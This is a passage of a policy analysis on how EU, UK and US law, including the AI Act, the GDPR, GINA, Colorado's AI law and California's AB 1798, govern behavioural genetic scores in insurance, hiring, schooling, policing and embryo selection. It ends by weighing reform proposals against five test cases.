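If the Commission is right, the ban covers genetic scores for same-sex sexual behaviour and probably those for churchgoing. The ban applies even if these scores predict poorly, since the Commission's examples include a system that merely "claims" to deduce people's religion from their faces or tattoos. It has no exception for consent, so a company probably could not sell an adult a prediction of their own sexual orientation. The ban does not affect studies that compare groups without categorising individuals.

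Intelligence, schooling and risk tolerance are not on the banned list. However, a system is high-risk if it uses biometric data to infer other sensitive characteristics, and the draft guidelines list ethnic origin, health and genetic data. A DNA score for depression would therefore be high-risk, and an ancestry test that uses AI to estimate ethnic origin might be too. Whether a risk tolerance score is high-risk depends on whether the score itself counts as genetic data under the GDPR, which remains unsettled.

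### Social scoring

The ban on social scoring covers AI that evaluates people "over a certain period of time", based on their social behaviour or on known, inferred or predicted personal characteristics. It applies if the score leads to worse treatment in a context unrelated to the one the data came from, or to treatment that is unjustified or out of proportion to the person's behaviour.

Much of this applies to the woman whose 2015 ancestry file gives her a high score for risk tolerance. The score predicts a personality characteristic, and a life insurer that raised her premium because of it would be using data she gave for another purpose. The European Commission gives a similar example of a banned practice, in which a life insurer sets premiums using unrelated spending data from a bank. But it would let a car insurer charge a driver more after a device in the car recorded speeding, if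 the increase was proportionate. The woman's score is a prediction from inherited variants rather than a record of her behaviour.

The difficulty is the phrase "over a certain period of time". The Commission takes it to mean data that spans a period, not a one-off rating, and a laboratory normally reads someone's DNA once. The Commission also warns against letting companies use the phrase to evade the ban, but the insurer probably has the better argument. It could add that the ban is not meant to affect lawful evaluation for a specific purpose, and that insurers routinely price by risk. If a regulator investigated, however, the insurer would have to show that the data was relevant and the higher premium justified, which would be hard for anything beyond a very small surcharge.

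### Predicting crime

The Act bans AI that predicts, based solely on profiling or personality traits, whether someone will commit a crime. According to its preamble, authorities should judge people on their actual behaviour. A police force that put people under surveillance because of high genetic scores for aggression would break this rule. The Commission counts applying a group profile to an individual as profiling, and a polygenic score similarly applies patterns learned from other people's DNA to an individual.

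Such a system would also be wrong about almost everyone it flagged. Suppose 2% of people commit a serious violent offence, and a genetic score explains 3% of the variation in the underlying tendency, which follows a bell curve. Among the tenth of people with the highest scores, only about 4% would commit such an offence. Police who watched everyone in that group would still miss about four-fifths of the offenders.

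One of the Commission's examples is a police tool that rates a child as riskier because a sibling has a high rating. The Commission considers the tool likely to be illegal. A prediction based on a brother's DNA would raise the same problem.

The word "solely" limits the ban. It does not apply when AI supports a human assessment already based on objective facts directly linked to a crime, and other evidence may also exempt a system if it is "real, substantial and meaningful". A probation service might therefore combine a genetic score with someone's recent conduct to estimate their risk of reoffending. The AI Act would classify that system as high-risk but would not ban it, though other laws might.

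### The high-risk list

The list of high-risk uses includes many of the decisions that GINA leaves out. The table assumes that the score counts as AI.

| Use of a behavioural DNA score | Position under the AI Act |
|---|---|
| School places a pupil by predicted ability | High-risk |
| Employer ranks applicants by risk tolerance | High-risk |
| Bank assesses a borrower | High-risk |
| Life or health insurer sets a premium | High-risk, or banned if it counts as social scoring |
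| Car insurer sets a premium | Not listed |
| Private landlord chooses a tenant | Not listed |
| Couple ranks embryos by predicted IQ | Not listed |

A use that is not listed could still come under a ban or the biometric rules. For consumer loans, the EU's Consumer Credit Directive is stricter than the AI Act. According to the European Commission, the directive requires lenders to assess borrowers on their finances and forbids them to use special category data, which includes genetic data. A bank that used an applicant's DNA file would probably break that law, even if the AI Act allowed it.

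The limits of the narrow insurance entry are in dispute. PensionsEurope (2026), which represents pension funds, wants the Commission to delete a reference to personal pensions from the draft guidelines because the Act mentions only life and health insurance. Pension providers have an interest in how long their customers will live, so they too might want genetic scores.

Companies can exempt some systems on the list, such as those that do only a narrow procedural task. But this exemption never applies to profiling, which includes using personal data to predict someone's health, reliability or behaviour, as a behavioural DNA score does. Adding a human reviewer does not change a system's classification.

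### What companies must do

High-risk uses are legal if companies meet certain conditions. The company that develops the system must assess its risks, document how it works, test it, design it so that people can oversee it, and register it in an EU database. The organisation that uses it must monitor it and tell people when it helps make decisions about them. Public bodies, lenders, and life and health insurers must also assess its effect on fundamental rights before they first use it. People can ask for an explanation of the system's role in a decision that significantly affects them.

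The rules on data could be the hardest for behavioural scores to meet. Training data must be sufficiently representative of the people the system will be used on. Genetic scores for schooling are much less accurate for people of African ancestry, so a developer would struggle to justify using one on all of a European city's pupils. The Act also requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy but sets no minimum, so a regulator would have to decide whether a score that explains 3% of the variation in a trait is accurate enough to help choose drivers.

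A company that met these conditions would still need a legal ground under the GDPR for processing genetic data. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* points out that the AI Act leaves the GDPR unaffected.

### Research and start dates

The Act exempts AI built and used only for scientific research, so a university can use a schooling score to study pupils' progress without following the high-risk rules. The exemption does not cover a company that turns the score into a product. Whether a system is high-risk depends on the purpose its developer states, so a research group that publishes weights for other scientists has not released a high-risk system. An employer who built a hiring tool from those weights would take on the developer's duties.

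The bans have applied since 2 February 2025. The high-risk rules for uses such as hiring and education were due to follow on 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. They now apply from 2 December 2027, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. For AI in regulated products, the date is 2 August 2028, according to Latvijas Banka, the Latvian central bank. Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026* reports that the Commission plans to adopt its final guidelines by the end of 2026.

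A European employer that ranks job applicants by DNA must already comply with the GDPR, national law and the AI Act's bans, but the Act's rules for high-risk systems do not apply until December 2027.

### Automated decisions under the GDPR

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that significantly affects them, such as the refusal of a loan or a job, if it is based solely on automated processing. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can give their side, contest the decision and ask for a human to intervene. For special category data, the organisation needs explicit consent or a law based on substantial public interest. An insurer that put the woman's DNA file through fully automated pricing could not rely on the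 contract alone.

A company cannot avoid Article 22 just by selling its scores to someone else. In *SCHUFA* (2023), a German credit agency calculated the probability that people would repay their debts, and lenders used the results. The EU's Court of Justice held that producing such a score can itself be an automated decision if the lender relies heavily on it. The same reasoning would cover a company that sold risk-tolerance scores to insurers, if the insurers relied heavily on them.

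Article 22 of the GDPR does not apply when a person plays a meaningful part in the decision, such as a recruiter who weighs a DNA score against an interview and sometimes overrules the score. The article still applies if the recruiter approves the computer's ranking without reading it, but a rejected applicant would find it hard to know which had happened. The AI Act will partly fix this, since its high-risk rules apply whether or not a human signs off.

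The right to contest a decision could be useful even though few people could dispute a score based on thousands of genetic variants. A driver rejected for a high risk-tolerance score could point to a clean driving record, though many young applicants would not have a driving record yet.

### The United Kingdom

Britain has no equivalent of the AI Act and relies mostly on data protection law and existing regulators. Its main equality law does not list genetic characteristics. In 2025 Parliament passed a law that weakens the UK version of Article 22. Since the change took effect in February 2026, organisations have been able to make more fully automated decisions as long as they provide safeguards. The law keeps stricter rules for special category data, which may not include a score sold without the DNA file. Privacy International objects in *PI's response to the UK Department for Science,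 Innovation & Technology* (2026) that the change shifts the burden from organisations to the people they make decisions about.

In September 2026, the UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called British law on AI "patchy and confused" (*Human Rights and the Regulation of AI*, 2026). No single body coordinates the regulation of AI, and the committee warned that people harmed by AI may get no redress. It also objected that large technology companies can pass liability to the organisations that use their systems. Its examples included software that profiles prisoners in ways that disproportionately affect ethnic minorities, and software that flags workers for discipline without good reason.

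The committee wants a dedicated AI Bill, a new regulator and a ban on the most dangerous uses. Its criticism applies to behavioural genetic scores. A British school that bought one would have to consider data protection law, education law and perhaps disability law, and no regulator would have checked the score first. The recommendations do not bind the government, which had two months to respond.

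### Colorado

In the United States, Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024 but replaced it before it took effect. The new law, signed on 14 May 2026, covers automated tools that "materially influence" important decisions about people, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). These include decisions about jobs, housing and healthcare. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) notes that the law now refers to "automated decision-making technology" instead of artificial intelligence. That wording could make it easier to cover a polygenic score, which is a weighted sum, because nobody would have to prove that the score is AI.

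Colorado's revised AI law requires organisations to tell people before using an automated decision tool and to keep records for three years, according to Particle.news' *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law and Replaces 2024 Rules*. It also provides for a plain-language explanation, the correction of wrong data and meaningful human review. But it dropped the 2024 law's requirement to assess a system's impact, so problems may emerge only after someone has lost a job or a flat.

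A Colorado tenant rejected because of a DNA score would have a right to learn about the tool and ask for a review, which GINA does not provide. The landlord could still reject the tenant after the review, unless another law forbade it. GINA already bans employers from rejecting job applicants because of such a score. Colorado's notice could help applicants discover a violation, but an employer knowingly breaking GINA might not send one.

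Colorado's AI law takes effect on 1 January 2027 if the state's attorney general finishes the necessary rules by then, according to Skadden's *Colorado Repeals and Replaces Its AI Act* (2026). A lawsuit by Elon Musk's company xAI could delay it. The federal government has also set up a task force to challenge state AI laws, so Colorado's protections may not last.

### Private and reproductive uses

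These laws mostly regulate what institutions do to people, so they offer less protection when people buy predictions for themselves or their families. The EU's high-risk list does not cover a personality report that an adult orders out of curiosity, unless the biometric rules apply. It also does not cover a private firm telling the parents of Nadia, the ICO's fictional young athlete, that she is a risk taker. The firm would still have to follow data protection law, but the AI Act would not require anyone to check the prediction's accuracy before her parents acted on it. If a sports academy later used the prediction to decide whom to admit, the high-risk rules on education might apply.

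These laws cover embryo selection even less. The high-risk entries on education, jobs, credit and insurance concern decisions about people who have been born, and an embryo has no right under Article 22 to contest its ranking. Software that predicts an embryo's risk of disease might count as a medical device, which could make it high-risk under the AI Act's product rules. Software that predicts IQ has no medical purpose, so it would probably fall outside those rules, just as it avoids FDA review in the United States. Each EU country's fertility law determines whether a clinic may choose an embryo for its predicted IQ.

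## Proposals for new protection

European AI law does little to regulate predictions that people buy for themselves, and most American law covers only particular data holders or decisions. Callier and Prince warn against a "passive regulatory approach" to behavioural scores. Some reformers want stricter rules on who may hold genetic data, while others want to restrict what anyone may do with a prediction.

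### Six values

The most detailed American plan comes from Ramanan and colleagues at Brown University. They ask which values a use of genetic data threatens, which weaknesses in the present system allow the threat, and what harm could follow. Their six values are:

- People alone decide whether to hand over their DNA.
- They own their genome and control who uses it and why.
- Their right to privacy includes inferences from their genome.
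- They may choose to know, or not to know, what others infer.
- Nobody may use genetic data to deprive them of opportunities such as education, credit or housing.
- People who bear the burdens of research share in its benefits.

A school that made pupils submit DNA and placed them by their genetic scores would violate the first and fifth values. Unsettled science and old law allow this, since Congress passed GINA five years before the first large GWAS of schooling. The harm could extend to a pupil's siblings, because a low score also reveals something about them.

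The framework is more useful for finding problems than for resolving conflicts, because it does not rank the values. For example, a woman who chooses to know her genetic risks may reveal something her brother has chosen not to know.

### Treating genetic data as always identifiable

American companies can often take DNA files out of privacy law by deleting the names. Ramanan and colleagues propose a new legal definition to stop this. It covers "any information relating to an individual's genetic characteristics", including information from a relative's sample, and treats all of it as identifiable. Farmer proposes that British law should always count genomic data as personal, so that nobody has to work out what a particular holder could do with it. Under the EDPB's draft, by contrast, the same file can be personal for a hospital and anonymous for a research institute.

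This definition would widen the scope of any law that used it. If Florida adopted it, the state's ban on life insurers' use of genetic information would probably cover a score for risk tolerance as well as one for cancer. In a state without such a ban, the definition alone would not restrict insurers.

The definition may be too broad. Eye colour is a genetic characteristic, so a driving licence that records it would contain genetic data. Legislators could limit the definition to DNA, RNA and anything calculated from them, but it would then exclude genetic traits that software infers from a photograph.

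The Health Information Privacy Reform Act, in the version the Senate committee approved (Alston & Bird, *HIPRA Advances Out of Senate HELP Committee*, 2026), would stop companies from de-identifying data just by deleting a list of identifiers. They would need at least an expert's finding that the risk of identification was very small, and the bill would ban re-identification. A small number of variants can identify one person, so a careful expert might refuse to certify a whole genome. The health department would also have to write binding rules on how much health data developers may use to train and run AI models. The bill will lapse unless both chambers pass it before the current Congress ends in early January 2027.

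A West Virginia bill goes further. Inside Privacy's *Utah and South Dakota Enact Genetic Privacy Laws* reports that the bill has no express exemption for de-identified data and would let people sue. It had not moved past introduction by spring 2026.

### Extending GINA

Ramanan and colleagues also want Congress to extend GINA to life, disability and long-term care insurance, and to housing and education. Their version would ban any other genetic barrier to opportunity, including kinds legislators have not foreseen.

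Life insurers are already offering genetic tests. In 2024 the American insurer MassMutual announced free tests for its customers from Genomics plc, a British company. MassMutual said that it would not receive individual results and that current premiums would not change. Ramanan and colleagues emphasise that the assurance about premiums covered only current ones.

An extended GINA would cover behavioural scores only if courts accepted that they are genetic information. The current wording suggests they are, but Congress could remove the doubt by adding one sentence that names behaviour and ability.

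On 30 September 2026, California's governor signed AB 1798, which stops life and disability insurers from asking for genetic information and, in most cases, from using it "directly or indirectly" to set prices. The text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *AB 1798* (2026), makes an exception for results in an applicant's medical record that help to rule out a suspected problem, if the applicant agrees. Consumer tests never qualify. The law should take effect in January 2027.

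AB 1798 defines genetic information in terms of disease, much as Florida's law does, so it probably does not cover the risk-tolerance score of the woman with the 2015 ancestry file. The law also forbids insurers from using a person's "full genome", but does not define the term. This ban might protect a customer with a complete genome sequence, but an ancestry file covers only a small part of the genome.

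Other states are considering similar rules. The Illinois General Assembly's *SB2799* (2026) would restrict life, disability and long-term care insurers, and had reached the Senate's calendar by February. The Rhode Island General Assembly's *H 7861* (2026) has much the same scope. In New York, supporters were still urging legislators in May to pass a bill, according to *State lawmakers push bill to stop insurance termination based on genetic tests* (Gault, 2026). Agency Checklists reports that a Massachusetts committee has heard a bill to close the same gap.

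Insurers say that the public will pay for these laws. *Restricting Underwriting Could Cost California Taxpayers Billions* (2026), from the life insurers' trade body ACLI, argues that AB 1798 will reduce access to private cover and increase spending on Medi-Cal, the state's health programme for people on low incomes. Like the adverse selection argument, this has some force for serious single-gene diseases but very little for behavioural scores.

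### A single regulator

Ramanan and colleagues recommend, third, a single regulatory framework for every holder of genetic data. Universities, hospitals and companies would need approval before they collected or stored any, and would have to commit to privacy, security and deletion. They would then need separate approval for each test that returns results to a person or a doctor, and would have to publish enough detail about the test for others to repeat the analysis.

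Publication would help outsiders check companies' claims, but the American plan sets no minimum accuracy, so a company could still sell a poor test if it described the test fully. Farmer proposes minimum accuracy standards, but only for disease predictions in British healthcare. The American plan also might not cover tests that institutions run for their own use. An insurer that calculated scores for itself would need approval to hold the data, but might not need approval for the test, because the result would go to neither the customer nor a doctor.

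The strictest proposals concern deletion and bankruptcy. If someone asks for their data to be removed, it must no longer influence "any downstream models", which for a neural network would usually mean retraining. Only an approved organisation could take over a bankrupt company's data. If none came forward, the company would have to destroy its samples, data and models beyond recovery, a process the team compares to handling nuclear waste.

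Two narrower bills in Congress cover consumer testing companies. One, the U.S. Senate's *Genomic Data Protection Act* (2025), would give customers a right to delete their genomic data. It would also apply to companies that buy data from testing firms, according to Inside Privacy's *U.S. Senate Introduces Genomic Data Protection Act*. The bill was still in committee in June 2026.

The U.S. Senate's *Don't Sell My DNA Act* (2025) would block the sale of genetic information in a bankruptcy unless "all affected persons" agreed in writing after the case began. The company would have to delete whatever it did not sell. Silence would count as refusal, and many people ignore letters from companies, so a buyer might get only a small part of the database. The bill also uses GINA's definition of genetic information, under which a customer's test result is also genetic information about their relatives.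 Read literally, "all affected persons" could include those relatives, which would make a sale almost impossible.

The Don't Sell My DNA Act does not mention trained models. The weights of a model built from millions of customers' data are not obviously genetic information about any of them, so a bankrupt company might have to delete the DNA data but still be free to sell the model. In August 2026, PolicyRisk still listed the bill's status as "introduced". Representatives Zoe Lofgren and Ben Cline have introduced a version in the House.

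### Bans on named uses

A use-based ban forbids anyone to base a specified decision, such as setting a life insurance premium, on a behavioural genetic prediction. The ban applies no matter who calculated the score or where the DNA came from.

Such a ban has to cover scores that people volunteer. Otherwise applicants with favourable scores would reveal them to get a discount, and insurers would start to assume that everyone else had unfavourable ones. It must also cover mixed scores. *Principles and Policy Recommendations for Comprehensive Genetic Data Governance* (2025), the published version of the Brown team's paper, warns about AI systems that combine genetic data with clinical, behavioural and environmental data. A company could claim that DNA made no difference to such a score, so the simplest rule is to forbid any DNA input.

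*Embryo Genetic Screening Polling and Policies*, from the Ethics and Public Policy Center, a conservative American think tank, suggests changing federal drug law. Congress could ban tests that claim to predict an embryo's intelligence or physical characteristics, or limit their sale and advertising. Congress could also require clinics that receive federal funds to stop using algorithms to predict traits unrelated to health, though this would not cover private clinics that take no federal money. An advertising ban would probably face a free-speech challenge unless it covered only misleading claims.

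Britain, Germany and France already ban polygenic embryo selection, but Live Science (2026) notes that loopholes remain. A ban would be controversial in the United States, where Dolan reports support for such screening. Supporters of a ban would have to explain why the state should forbid a private choice among healthy embryos. A ban on life insurers' scores is easier to justify, because the customer did not ask for the score and bears the cost.

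Britain has not settled which other uses to ban. Farmer recommends a citizens' assembly on genomic discrimination in areas such as employment and education, where ordinary people would hear evidence and make recommendations. Farmer also wants to turn the voluntary insurance code into law and extend it to every kind of insurance. But the proposed definition of a predictive test mentions disease and drug responses, not behaviour, so Parliament would need to add behaviour to be sure of covering a risk-tolerance score.

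### A right to reasonable inferences

Under current British law, someone with an ancestry file can correct a wrong fact but has little chance of overturning a prediction. *A Right to Reasonable Inferences*, a 2019 paper by Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt of the Oxford Internet Institute, proposed a remedy for high-risk inferences, meaning those that invade privacy or damage someone's reputation, are hard to verify, and are used in important decisions.

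Before using such an inference, an organisation would have to show that the data is an acceptable basis for it, that the inference is relevant to the decision, and that the data and method are reliable. The person it concerns could then challenge the inference as unreasonable.

A life insurer would struggle to defend a large surcharge based on a score that explains under 3% of the variation in risk tolerance. But it might be able to defend the $21 surcharge in the earlier pricing example, because a weak predictor can justify a small price difference. Legislators or courts would also have to decide whether DNA is ever an acceptable basis for judging personality. If they decided it never is, the right would work much like a ban.

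The right covers inferences from any kind of data, which answers part of Solove's objection to lists of sensitive data. Solove cites an overview of 327 studies in which researchers inferred traits such as health, education and social class. But the right could require companies to justify a huge number of routine predictions, so whether it was workable would depend on how "high-risk" was defined.

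### Conditions on weights and scores

Biobanks and researchers could also attach conditions to what they release. UK Biobank, for example, could approve a study of intelligence only if the researchers agreed to prohibit anyone from using the resulting weights to rank embryos or price insurance. Anyone who downloaded the weights would have to accept the same terms and require them of anyone they shared the weights with.

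Restrictions on access and use have precedents. Scientists who study 23andMe's customers may publish results for only a limited number of variants, and other researchers must sign an agreement to get the rest. The licence for BLOOM, an open language model released in 2022, forbids certain uses.

A licence binds only people who accept it. If someone posted the weights elsewhere, a company that found them there could argue that it had never accepted the licence. Copyright may not help, because American law does not protect facts, and an estimated effect size closely resembles a fact. Conditions work best while a biobank can still refuse future applications from anyone who breaks them.

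### Five test cases

The table applies each proposal to the same five cases. In the first, an American company ranks a couple's embryos by predicted IQ. In the second, a life insurer charges the woman more because of her risk-tolerance score. In the third, a school puts a girl in a lower set because of her genetic score for schooling. In the fourth, an AI company buys DNA files, with names removed, from a bankrupt testing firm and trains a model of intelligence on them. In the fifth, an employer uses software to guess from a photograph that an applicant has an inherited syndrome.

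| Proposal | Embryo IQ ranking | Life insurer's score | School placement | Bankrupt firm's data | Trait guessed without DNA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always-identifiable definition | No | Only where a law already restricts life insurers | Only where a law already covers schools | Yes, where a law requires consent to transfers | Counts as genetic data, but a separate ban is needed |
| Extended GINA | No | Yes, if behaviour counts | Yes, if behaviour counts | No | No |
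| Single regulator | Company must publish its methods but may sell | Insurer needs approval to hold the data | School needs approval to hold the data | Yes | Probably not |
| Bans on named uses | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Only if the ban includes guesses |
| Right to reasonable inferences | No | Yes for a large surcharge, perhaps not for a small one | Probably | No | Yes |
| Conditions on weights | New weights only | New weights only | New weights only | Only if the court attaches them to the sale | No |

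No proposal covers all five cases. Bans on specific uses stop the three decisions based on DNA scores, but they leave the AI company free to train its model. A regulator could stop the sale, but it would still let an approved company rank embryos. To cover every case, a legislature would need at least a rule on data transfers, a list of banned uses, and some protection against guesses made without DNA.

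Predictions about embryos are the hardest case for laws built on individual rights, because the parents want the prediction and an embryo cannot challenge an inference or bring a discrimination claim. Only a ban would stop the service altogether, but advertising rules could at least make companies state the gain over an average embryo rather than over the worst one.

### Whether DNA deserves special rules

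Critics call the idea that DNA needs its own laws "genetic exceptionalism". The bioethicist Thomas Murray argued against it in 1997. Other medical facts also predict the future, affect relatives and carry stigma, as an HIV infection can. Special rules can therefore treat similar people differently. Under an extended GINA, a life insurer could not charge a woman more for a genetic risk of heart disease, but it could charge her neighbour more for high cholesterol, even if the neighbour had done nothing to cause it.

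The objection is even stronger for behavioural scores because they predict so little. A special law might also encourage people to think that DNA reveals who they really are, a kind of genetic determinism that worries Ramanan and colleagues.

Defenders of special rules reply that people cannot change their DNA and that they share it with relatives. Neither fact alone justifies special rules, since people also cannot change their year of birth or their mother's education, and a whole household shares a postcode. But unlike almost all other records, a single DNA sample can support thousands of predictions about a person and their relatives, including predictions that nobody has invented yet, and it remains useful for the person's whole life.

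This is a good reason for special rules on who may hold and copy DNA files, but a weaker one for treating a DNA score differently from other predictions of the same trait. If an insurer wrongly decides that a woman is reckless, she pays the same surcharge whether the insurer used her DNA or her phone records.

Legislators can also extend genetic privacy laws to similar data. From January 2027, Illinois's genetic privacy law will cover biomarkers, such as proteins in the blood that indicate Alzheimer's disease, according to the Alzheimer's Impact Movement's *Illinois Passes Privacy Protection for Alzheimer's*. This extension concerns health, so it does not help someone with an unwelcome personality score.

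### Better predictors that are already lawful

Schools may lawfully use pupils' marks, and many insurers may use postcodes. A mother's education predicts her child's schooling about as well as the child's DNA does, and earlier marks predict later marks far better than DNA does. Critics can therefore ask why the law should ban predictions from DNA when it allows more accurate predictions from marks.

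Opponents of a ban can also argue that it might hurt poor children. A school that relies on family background will expect little of every child from a poor home, but a genetic score could pick out a child with unusual promise. Harden and colleagues reported that 31% of pupils with high genetic scores took calculus in good schools, compared with 24% of pupils with the same scores in poorly performing schools. A school might want to identify the high-scoring pupils who are not taking calculus.

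Ramanan and colleagues reply that social policy can change parents' education and income but not DNA. That is true of a population over a generation, but it does not help a girl whose mother left school at 16. Marks are a better comparison because they record what a pupil has done, the pupil can improve them, and a teacher can correct mistakes in them. They would also identify most of the promising pupils without a DNA test.

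Because other predictors are strong, a ban on using genetic scores would also sacrifice little accuracy. A school that already has pupils' marks, for example, gains very little from a genetic score. This does not justify the use of postcodes. If people should not suffer for things they cannot control, pricing by postcode also needs justification, and a right to reasonable inferences would be one way to require it.

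### The cost to research

A broad definition of genetic data could harm medicine. Doctors often diagnose a child with a rare disease by comparing the child's variants with those of thousands of other people. If American research rules treated every such record as identifiable, scientists might need consent or an ethics board's approval for work that now needs neither. Consent would be hard to get for many old samples because the donors have died or moved. Before the 2017 revision of the Common Rule, officials proposed requiring consent for research on nearly all biological samples, even those without names, but dropped the plan after strong opposition from researchers.

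Inside Privacy reports that Wisconsin's governor vetoed even a narrow bill in March 2026, citing possible harm to medical work and international research. The bill would have limited foreign adversaries' access to genomic data.

Requiring that deleted data no longer influence any model would be especially expensive. If 500 of UK Biobank's 500,000 participants withdrew in a year, developers would have to update the affected models more than once a day on average, or batch the withdrawals and retrain occasionally.

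Supporters can point out that classing genetic data as identifiable does not have to prevent its use in research. UK Biobank handles its participants' data under the UK GDPR and still supports a great deal of research. The burden depends on the duties that come with the classification. A rule that required secure storage and banned re-identification would be much less burdensome than one that required new consent for each study. Alston & Bird note that the Senate's health privacy bill excludes information covered by the existing rules on human-subjects research. The West Virginia bill also exempts research, but only with each person's express consent, which would be much harder to get for old samples.

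Exemptions need limits. If a company can train a model under a research exemption and then sell it to insurers, the exemption defeats the rule's purpose. The law could let researchers use the data freely but apply the full rules once anyone turns the results into a product.

### Scores that are already public

No new law can recall weights that researchers have already published. Conditions on future weights may not help much with predictions of schooling, because larger samples now improve those scores only slightly, so the old weights will remain almost as good as new ones for some time. Conditions may help more with intelligence, since companies have recently reported much better scores than the early published ones.

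If researchers stopped publishing weights, companies with their own datasets could still sell scores, and outsiders would find it harder to check the companies' claims.

Bans on uses avoid much of this problem. A life insurer that is barred from pricing by DNA gains nothing from free weights, and neither does a school that is barred from using them to place pupils. A ban on embryo ranking would be less effective, because couples could calculate the scores themselves or send the files abroad, as some British couples have. It would still stop companies from advertising the service, which would probably reduce demand.

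### Enforcing rules on data and rules on uses

Rules on data can prevent harm before anyone makes a decision. To enforce them, a regulator needs a register of who holds the data, the power to inspect the holders, and penalties large enough to deter big companies. Even these may not be enough, since UK Biobank's data leaked through hospitals it had approved.

Rules on how genetic data is used can be enforced without finding every copy of the data, but someone has to discover that it was used in a forbidden way. GINA's record on this is discouraging, since the warehouse workers in Georgia won their case over the request for their DNA, not over its use. A ban on use therefore works better alongside a ban on requesting the data, which is easier to enforce. Legislators could also require institutions to disclose which types of data they used in a decision. An institution that held a person's DNA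 data could be required to prove that it did not use the data in that decision.

The size of the penalty also matters. Suppose an insurer in California used a genetic disease score to add $21 a year to the premiums of 100,000 customers, collecting an extra $2.1 million a year. AB 1798 sets an administrative penalty of at least $15,000 for each knowing violation, so if every customer counted separately, the insurer would owe at least $1.5 billion. But if the overcharging was inadvertent, the law would treat it as a single violation, and the administrative penalty for a first offence would be at most $2,500. An insurer that bought its pricing software from another company would therefore have a strong incentive to say it did not know the software used genetic data. Regulators could prevent this by requiring insurers to check whether their software uses genetic data before they set any prices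 with it.
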